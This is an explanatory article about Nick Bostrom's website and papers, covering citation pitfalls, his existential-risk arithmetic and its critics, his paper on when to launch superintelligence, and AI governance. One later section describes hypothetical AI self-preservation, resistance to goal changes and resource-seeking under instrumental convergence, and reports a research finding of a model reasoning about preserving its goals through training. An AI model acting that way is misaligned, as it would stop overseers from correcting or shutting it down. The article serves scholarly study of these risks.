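# Nick Bostrom's website nickbostrom.com and its papers on existential risk

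## What is on nickbostrom.com, and how should it be used as a source?

Nickbostrom.com is the personal website of Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who writes mainly about the long-term future of humanity. It holds free copies of his papers, including early and much-discussed texts on existential risk and superintelligence. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Some of the texts are working papers, which Bostrom has posted, often with a version number, before or without journal publication. Anyone citing the site therefore needs to know which version of a paper they are reading and whether it is a working paper or a published one.

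Bostrom earned his doctorate at the London School of Economics, lectured at Yale from 2000 to 2002 and came to Oxford in 2003, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. In 2005 he founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, as the journalist Tom Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. The first grant paid for a few people for three years, but the institute lasted nineteen years and grew to about fifty people, working on catastrophic risks, human enhancement, AI safety and AI governance. It closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. On his home page Bostrom calls this "bureaucratic strangulation". Oxford told Ough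 only that it regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided on closure after considering this. Bostrom recalls that the university cited a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. He is now founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit named after his term for the study of how present choices affect long-term outcomes.

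In January 2023, Bostrom used *Apology for an Old Email* to publish and repudiate a racist message he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archive, as The Daily Beast reported at the time. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August 2023, it told him that it did not consider him a racist and judged his apology sincere. He later added an extract from that finding to the apology on his site.

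### The papers and the companion sites

Bostrom sorts his papers under broad headings: ethics and policy, transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits), decision theory, risk and the future, technology, philosophy of mind, and anthropics and probability. A typical entry has a short description, the place of publication and links to a PDF or a web page, and many also have an audio reading. Volunteers and others have translated a good number of the papers. "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" is available in Arabic, German, Italian, Slovenian, Portuguese and Spanish, and the 2003 *Transhumanist FAQ* is available in eight languages. Interviews, lectures, a cycle of Swedish poems and a fictional television interview with an uploaded dog are listed lower down.

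The descriptions promote the papers and are poor substitutes for them. For example, the blurb for the 2002 paper that introduced Bostrom's classification of existential risks describes them as "ways in which we could screw up badly and permanently", which is unsuitable to quote as his definition.

Bostrom tells visitors to check the home page for new work, since his newsletter goes out very rarely. A copy of that page on the reference site Longterm Wiki lists recent additions, beginning with two working papers, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026) and "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI", followed by an item called "Sandcastles". The word "NEW" elsewhere on the page doesn't reliably mark recent work, since Bostrom has attached it to "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", a working paper from 2024, and to his book *Deep Utopia*, published in March 2024.

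Three further sites make up what he calls his "virtual estate". Simulation-argument.com covers the question of whether we live in a computer simulation, existential-risk.org covers human extinction scenarios, and anthropic-principle.com covers observation selection effects, the subject of his doctoral thesis. The title page of the thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom, 2000), gives nickbostrom.com as his homepage and anthropic-principle.com as the place to find the thesis. In the acknowledgements he promised to keep posting working papers there. An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because every observation needs an observer in a position to make it. His first illustration is a fishing net that cannot catch anything under 20 centimetres, so its catch gives no information about the smallest fish in the lake. The thesis grew into the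 book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), where he names the site as a preprint archive for the field.

The *Preprint archive* page now opens with a notice that its keepers have stopped updating it, and the separate list, *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle by Nick Bostrom*, stops at 2010. The archive is still a good annotated reading list for the debate about the anthropic principle up to about that year. It covers six topics and includes many of Bostrom's opponents. Ken Olum, Bradley Monton and Elliott Sober all have entries, mostly with links to open copies. However, Bostrom wrote the annotations and is himself a party to the dispute. He describes one critic, Dennis Dieks, as a "closet supporter" of an assumption that Bostrom rejects, and concedes that Dieks would vigorously deny it.

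### One paper, several texts

Many of the papers went through public drafts, and some changed title between versions. The table gives six examples, with the version of each that a careful writer would normally cite.

| Work | Known texts | Cite |
|---|---|---|
| "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" | Working paper, version 3.15 (2018); *Global Policy* (2019) | The journal text |
| "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" | First version 2016; version 4.3 (2018); chapter in an Oxford University Press volume (2020) | The chapter |
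| "Infinite Ethics" | Draft 2003; *Analysis and Metaphysics* (2011) | The journal text; the draft only for the history of the idea |
| "How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?" | One page in *Nature* (2005); an expanded text on the site | Whichever contains the claim |
| "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" | Version 1.21 (2023); journal publication "forthcoming" | The version, unless the journal text has appeared |
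| "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" | Version 1.0 (2026); no journal | The version, with its number |

The AI policy paper appears under three titles and could easily be mistaken for three works. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, the 2018 text by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (first version 2016), gives an earlier title in a footnote, "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI". Bostrom's CV lists the chapter as "Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence" and dates the book to 2019, so a bibliography compiled from the CV would not match one compiled from the PDF.

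Xiaohu Zhu's Chinese translation of the vulnerable world paper, Bostrom (2018), *弱势世界假设*, follows version 3.15, so it predates the article in *Global Policy*. It also mistranslates a key passage, the parenthesis in which Bostrom says how likely he thinks the hypothesis is. In a literal reading of the Chinese, he calls the matter open, then says he thinks the hypothesis is false, then says this seems unreasonable to him. The sentence only makes sense as a garbled version of the claim that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false. A writer who relied on the translation could report roughly the opposite of what Bostrom meant.

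Old forecasts need similar care. The site's version of "How Long Before Superintelligence?" is a 2008 update of a 1998 article. Anyone judging Bostrom's 1998 predictions needs the original printing, because he knew more when he updated the article.

A claim about what Bostrom has argued in print should cite the published text and its page numbers. Where there is no published text, the citation should give the version number and year, and the person citing it should keep a copy because the text at that address may change. For example, the forum posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has a "canonical link" to the future revised version, so a reader who follows it later may find different wording from what was quoted. The date an idea first appeared is best supported by a text that someone other than the author has dated, such as the thesis, which has examiners and an approval date.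 A note on a home page that a draft existed in 2003 is decent evidence, but it comes from the author himself.

### What the site can and cannot prove

A PDF on nickbostrom.com is very good evidence that Bostrom wrote the text and was willing to put his name to it, but much weaker evidence of anything that depends on other people.

A reader should confirm with the journal that a paper was published, because the heading "Journal papers" in Bostrom's CV doesn't establish publication or peer review. It includes at least three items that he himself describes as working papers: "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024), "Base Camp for Mt. Ethics" (2022) and "Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification" (2014). It also covers a magazine article in *MIT Technology Review* and a book review in *Nature*. The entry for the vulnerable world paper still has "forthcoming" beside a 2019 issue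 number, although the CV records events of 2024. This doesn't look like an attempt to mislead, since the entries are labelled. Occasionally there is better evidence of refereeing. In his thesis, for example, Bostrom thanks anonymous referees at *Mind* and *Erkenntnis* for comments on the articles behind two chapters.

The number of unpublished papers partly reflects how the institute worked. Ough reports that its researchers felt less and less pressure to publish through traditional channels. Niel Bowerman, once its assistant director, told him that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An unrefereed paper by Bostrom may still have had dozens of expert readers; the AI policy paper's acknowledgements thank 37 people by name. But Bostrom chose most of those readers himself, and they could not reject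 the paper.

The CV also contains errors that matter to anyone copying a reference. It lists "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), one of his central papers, with "Reduction" in place of "Prevention". It also lists his 2003 reply to Ken Olum as a paper on the Self-Sampling Assumption, but the paper's title refers to the Self-Indication Assumption, a different principle for reasoning about one's own existence, which Bostrom was arguing against.

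The site is harder to use for questions of credit. Bostrom writes that he has "originated or contributed to" a long list of ideas, from existential risk to the unilateralist's curse, without distinguishing the ones he originated. He also lists co-authors after "with", which hides the order of names. "Racing to the Precipice", a model of competition between AI developers, reads on the home page like a Bostrom paper with two helpers, and the CV entry for the journal version omits the other two. The institute's own list of key papers puts Stuart Armstrong first. Authorship should therefore be taken from the published title page. Bostrom can be generous about crediting others for having an idea first. In the preprint archive, he writes that Dieks was, as far as he knew, the first to give a standard reply to the Doomsday argument, the argument that humanity is likelier to die out soon than people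 suppose.

The site is nearly useless as a source on how Bostrom's work has been received. It lists prizes for the books and praise from Bill Gates, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, but the praise was chosen to promote the books, and some of it has little content, such as Musk's one-word comment on *Deep Utopia*, "Yeah." The CV gives a total for academic citations without a date or the index used, so the figure is unfit to quote. Outside sources are more useful even on small points such as publication dates. The title page of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) has a year but no month. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter dated 16 February, discussed the paper, so it must have been public by then, though this doesn't show whether its argument is good.

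The institute's closure is a fair test of the site as a record of Bostrom's career. The home page blames only the faculty administration, but other insiders also blamed the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its scholars programme, resigned in 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but faulted him for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The institute's final report conceded that it had invested too little in university politics, as the student newspaper Cherwell noted in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The first two criticisms appear in Ough's chapter, which Bostrom hosts on his site and links to from the home page, so a reader has to open the chapter to find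 the case against his account.

### How Bostrom asks to be read

Bostrom says on his website that some of his older work is dated or lacks depth. He calls "When Machines Outsmart Humans" (2003) "still obsolete", labels a group of early papers "old, cobwebbed", and says the *Transhumanist FAQ* feels like something from another era. He describes "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", also from 2003, as "Some cursory notes; not very in-depth." Critics may still dispute these texts, and should where later writers rely on them, but it would be a mistake to present them as his current position.

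Bostrom also complains that people who have read only part of his work take him for a gung-ho transhumanist, an enemy of AI, or a fanatic who would support any policy that promised to reduce existential risk. He says this is because in many of the papers he isolates one piece of a problem or traces what would follow from particular assumptions, while his overall views are "far more nuanced, complex, and tentative".

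An author has an obvious interest in saying this, since it lets him take credit for an argument while disowning its conclusion, but the papers often support his claim. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn explicitly assume that superintelligence will arrive this century, and tell sceptical readers to regard the analysis as an intellectual exercise. In the vulnerable world paper, Bostrom says he is not trying to show that the hypothesis is true. The timing paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, and in the forum posting he adds that deciding which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors. Quoting the conclusions of these papers without their stated assumptions or limits misreports them.

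Titles can mislead in the same way. Bostrom thinks the Doomsday Argument is inconclusive, and he wrote much of *Anthropic Bias* to explain where it fails. But in "The Doomsday Argument Is Alive and Kicking" (1999) he rebuts five objections to it, and a reader who stopped there would assume that he accepts it.

The plea has limits, because in some papers he argues outright for a conclusion. In "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", he argues in the first person that some posthuman ways of living would be extremely worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be good for human beings. He also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He may fairly object to being called "gung-ho", but a critic who calls him a transhumanist on the basis of that paper has not misread him.

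## Should reducing existential risk come before speed?

Bostrom's answer, given in a single 2003 paper, depends on whose interests count. On the impersonal view, which counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, he argues that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a very long delay in technological progress. The person-affecting view counts mainly people who exist now or will exist anyway, and he argues that on this view delay does great harm because existing people die while they wait. Critics have since challenged the arithmetic of the case for safety and the moral assumptions of the case for speed.

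### The case for putting safety first

In "Existential Risks" (2002), the paper that defined the term, Bostrom distinguished existential risks from other disasters by their scope and severity. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation later recovered. He sorted the possible outcomes into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (humanity survives but can never develop much further), "shrieks" (an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow part of what would be desirable) and "whimpers" (an advanced civilisation gradually loses what made it valuable). He argued that societies cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because they would have no chance to learn from a failure.

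The ethical argument came a year later in "Astronomical Waste", published in the journal *Utilitas*. Bostrom first estimates how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could get 10^42 computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human brain takes 10^17, the supercluster could run 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives, or very roughly 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that simulated minds would be people, he also gives an estimate for biological humans. With 10^10 of them around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second.

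Bostrom argues that, even given these figures, reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because a delay would lose far less than a catastrophe. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use the stars for at least a billion years, and produced value at a steady rate, starting a year late would lose at most a billionth of the total. An existential catastrophe would lose all of it. Cutting the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore gain 1% of the total in expectation, as much as avoiding a delay of at least 10 million years. Any realistic delay would be far shorter, so Bostrom concludes that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

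The exact number of stars hardly matters, since a bigger future increases the losses from both delay and catastrophe. The argument relies heavily on assuming that creating happy people makes the world better and that distant value counts almost as much as near value. Bostrom says the argument can tolerate some discounting of the future, but at a steady 1% a year, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year of delay.

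"Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) argues that the case holds even with far fewer future lives. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, they would live 10^18 years in total, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would then have an expected value of a hundred million lives (10^-8 × 10^16). Bostrom's practical rule, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

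### How much is a small reduction worth?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad grants Bostrom's utilitarian assumptions but disputes his calculations. The 10^-8 in the 2013 paper is a change in humanity's total risk over a billion years (ten million centuries). If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach 10^-8, r must be about 1.8 × 10^-6, or roughly two in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10^-6, a slip that doesn't affect his point.) He cites estimates of 15 to 20% for this century, about a hundred thousand times higher. Such a small reduction in total risk could therefore require an enormous improvement in safety, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

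It is more useful to ask what people gain by reducing risk in their own century. On the formula Thorstad uses, a cut of size f is worth f × v ÷ r lives, where v is the number of lives per century and r is a constant risk per century. With Bostrom's billion lives per century, a cut of 10^-8 is worth about 1,000 lives if r is 1% and about 50 if r is 20%, compared with Bostrom's figure of 100 million. The same correction reduces the delay that greater safety would justify in "Astronomical Waste". At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries, and 1% of that is five years.

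This is awkward for pessimists, because the more dangerous they think the world is, the less they should expect to gain by removing any one danger. Thorstad illustrates this with Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Their most favourable model gives a cost of between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because people who escape one catastrophe may soon die in another. If the spending reduces risk only in this century, the cost is $250 to $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If the background risk is 1% instead of 20%, however, the same model gives $50 or less, so the spending still looks good.

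Thorstad's third complaint is that Bostrom and others assume a full planet. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. This is Thorstad's weakest point, because the projection extends today's family habits over many centuries and he leaves out digital minds, which account for nearly all of Bostrom's 10^38.

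The main published answer to the argument about repeated risk is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Toby Ord defended in *The Precipice* (2020). On this hypothesis, risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Thorstad accepts that this would keep the value of reducing risk high, and mostly leaves it aside. If the hypothesis is true, surviving the dangerous period secures most of the long future, and Bostrom's calculations are about right. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that risk falls close to zero after this century would make a 10^-8 cut in existential risk worth about 100,000 lives in expectation. Thorstad is right that the 2013 figure depends on a large unstated assumption about future safety, but his argument defeats the priority on existential risk only for someone who is almost certain that the danger will last, or who refuses to base decisions on small chances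 of huge benefits.

The hypothesis doesn't always favour caution. In a footnote to his timing paper, Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth can shorten the dangerous period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raises risk in the short term.

### Is survival the only thing that matters?

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, agree that the far future matters enormously, but deny that preventing catastrophe is the only good way to improve it. They imagine governments deciding whether to form a strong world government to stop bioterrorism. It would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian rule and make the whole future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours forming the world government, even though the expected value would then be 95% of what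 a safe, free future would be worth, compared with 99% without it.

The rule would be safe if futures were nearly all either almost worthless or almost the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons to believe this. The first is that any decent civilisation may eventually converge on the best way to live, but an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. The second is that value may have a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would reach, but there is no equally plausible limit on how bad things can get, so futures with great suffering would still differ widely. The third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary uses. They are undecided about this, but point out that rival groups might divide up space, and the value of the future would then depend on how much space the better groups controlled. They also expect some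 decisions this century, such as those on digital beings' legal rights, to become effectively permanent.

One obvious defence of maxipok is that Bostrom called it a rule of thumb at best. He also wrote, in a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, that existential risk is a less useful concept if likely futures vary continuously in value. They test the stricter claim that, in the most important decisions, any nearly optimal action is also nearly optimal at reducing existential risk. A counterexample can refute that claim, but to discredit a rule of thumb, a critic has to offer a rule that works better. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, because rival governments could agree to avoid extinction far more easily than they could agree on which institutions to make permanent.

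Still, Bostrom invited the stricter reading when he gave existential risk the first four places on the utilitarian's list. The rule is most likely to mislead in cases like the world government example, where a small gain in safety comes with a lasting loss of freedom.

### What if only existing people count?

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom asks what a utilitarian should do if she cares mainly about people who already exist. If none of them will live to see humanity settle the stars, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. That would be a terrible loss, but comparable in scale to world poverty or disease. However, Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance of radical life extension within current lifetimes below about 1%, and even a 1% chance of a vastly longer and better life could outweigh everything else. She would then want humanity to survive and existing people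 to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom concluded that she should stress the speed of technological development, and weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Bostrom's "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026) develops this passage into a set of models. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In the simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. People have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

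(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The general version allows for differences in the quality of life. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant risk m, life expectancy is 1/m, so its quality-adjusted value is q/m. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q1/m1 exceeds q0/m0, which means

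x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

If life also became twice as good, the 97% threshold would rise to 98.6% and the 33% threshold to 67%.

The threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed lifespan. With a lifespan of 200 years instead of 1,400, it would be 80%. When a reader objected to the 1,400 figure, Bostrom replied that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of risk.

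The next model adds the option of launching later, instead of only now or never. Safety research reduces the risk each year, but 2.5% of people also die each year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level every year. An immediate launch gives people an average of 700 more years of life. The best plan is to wait 9.4 years, which raises the average to about 910. By then the risk is about 19%, and about 79% of people are still alive. After that point, each further year of waiting loses more expected years of life to ordinary deaths than it saves through safety research.

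Bostrom then adds further assumptions, one at a time. The table shows the best wait when the starting risk is 50%.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
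| As above, and each extra year of life worth less than the last | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. If life after launch is much better, discounting can instead shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner. These assumptions hardly matter when safety research is fast, but when it is slow they can change the answer from launching immediately to waiting three decades, so any single number quoted from the paper should come with its assumptions.

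Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a more detailed model. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, because researchers can then study the actual system. In his main scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is often 1.3 years, exactly as long as the assumed period of rapid progress. If AGI would otherwise arrive in five years and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan in one scenario is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. The advice therefore depends on a guess about how quickly safety research would advance, and Bostrom offers no measurements to support it.

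He also argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the wait further. He warns that a pause can backfire by coming too early, pushing development towards less careful groups, or becoming permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when competitors catch up.

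### Objections to the timing paper

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper "a bit of a shock" from a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. The 2003 passage makes it less surprising, but Häggström's objections don't depend on whether Bostrom changed his mind. One objection is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, because a patient can refuse an operation.

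Bostrom gave a partial answer when discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, whoever has the right to decide. That justifies doing the analysis, but it doesn't address the people who would refuse and would still face the same risk as everyone else.

Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what people want. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit similarly argued on LessWrong that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that a count of healthy years misses much of this. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and that the wish for the world to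 continue belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. The reply about families is reasonable, but the wish for humanity to continue is a preference of existing people, so a person-affecting analysis has no obvious reason to leave it out.

Another LessWrong commenter accused Bostrom of making conditional claims and then restating them without the conditions. The paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if the interests of existing people are all that count. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may deserve some weight in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision. He added that his earlier papers worked mostly from the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments decide.

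The criticism is fair as far as the wording goes. Bostrom states that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he immediately gives his advice about harbours and berths. He told a commenter that it would risk being "highly misleading" to call a 97% risk acceptable, yet the table containing that figure is titled "Acceptable AI-risk". The two copies of version 1.0 also differ on a central claim. It "becomes clear" in the PDF, but "becomes plausible" in the forum text, that people alive today can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon.

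Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest very long lives. The commenter argued that most people would find that plan monstrous, yet the gamble is worse if future generations matter at all, because the plan leaves survivors. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the plan would produce extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. Both points are sensible, but the simplest model includes neither, and this supports the commenter's view that life expectancy alone is a poor guide.

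The same commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for existing people is eight months. If they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait 11 years. They would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

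That makes it important that the paper leaves out timing from the impersonal view. Bostrom originally planned to cover it, but left it for future work that "might never get done". Häggström holds him responsible for that choice, arguing that if superintelligence could arrive soon, what a philosopher publishes now matters more than what he postpones. He fears that policymakers and AI executives will take the paper as encouragement to hurry.

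## What did the papers say about governing superintelligence and other dangerous inventions?

In his papers on dangerous technology, Bostrom worries that people may invent things they cannot control, but his remedies have varied widely. In 2019 he argued that general protection against such inventions would require near-total surveillance and much stronger global governance. In 2025 he put forward a model close to current practice, in which companies build advanced AI and people around the world buy shares in them. His earlier papers on superintelligence explain why he thought it would need governing.

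### When superintelligence might come, and what it might want

Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made the case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. He estimated that the brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second, assuming about 10^11 neurons with 5 × 10^3 synapses each, and 10^2 signals of 5 bits per synapse each second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, scaling up from the retina, had estimated only 10^14. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024.

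The forecast could still come true. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would also have to surpass the best humans in general wisdom and social skills, which current systems do not. OpenAI estimated the same month, in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help. On his home page Bostrom now calls superintelligence "presumably not very far off". He was less accurate about the method. He expected developers to imitate the brain's learning rules, and thought that backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use backpropagation to train the largest models.

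Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends two theses about what a superintelligent machine would do. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could therefore want only to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows minor exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is possible, and that giving a machine a humane goal might be very hard in practice.

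The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The paperclip machine has reason to stay switched on, because it can then make more paperclips, and to stop anyone changing its goal, because a machine with another goal would make fewer. It could harm people without hating them, because they might interfere with its plans and are made of matter it can use.

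Giving a machine a modest goal may not stop it from gathering more and more resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued. He also describes exceptions to the tendency of machines to expand and preserve their goals. A machine with powerful rivals may find that expansion takes too many resources, and one that needs partners may change its own goals to earn their trust.

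Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called reasoning of this kind too theoretical in a 2026 essay. The philosophers Müller and Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), think the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. People who expect a machine to escape human control imagine something like a human mind, only better, but when they expect it to keep a goal like making paperclips, they imagine a planner that never questions its goals. Humans question their goals and sometimes change them, so Müller and Cannon see no reason why a general superintelligence would not.

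Bostrom had already answered part of this. He accepts that a fully rational agent might recognise moral truths and feel moved by them, but argues that a machine could lack that ability and still plan very well. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine that can only plan would be dangerous, since a chess program has no information about anything beyond its board. That objection was stronger in 2021 than it is now, when AI agents write software and use the web. The ability to reflect also doesn't guarantee good goals, because an agent has to judge a new goal by the values it already holds. The case for concern requires only that a very capable machine might keep a harmful goal. Müller and Cannon show only that this is not inevitable, although they set out to show more.

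A real model has now shown what looks like the goal preservation Bostrom predicted. In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported, in "GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior", that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The findings don't show whether models seek resources or survival.

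### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* widens the subject from AI to invention in general. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one by luck, and inventions can't be uninvented.

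To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changes a fact of physics. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines that when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough to make a bomb. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, expelled students would speculate about the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. Police could confiscate batteries and glass, but not before extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious had destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance and frequent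 police raids.

The vulnerable world hypothesis says that the real urn contains something comparable. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which describes the present world, has three features:

- States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law.
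- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but losing that many people is still far short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose this threshold because someone who dislikes surveillance or world government might accept either to prevent a disaster of that size. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but warns against being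 confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual carries it out | "Easy nukes" | Extremely effective policing |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first survives almost unharmed | Strong global governance |
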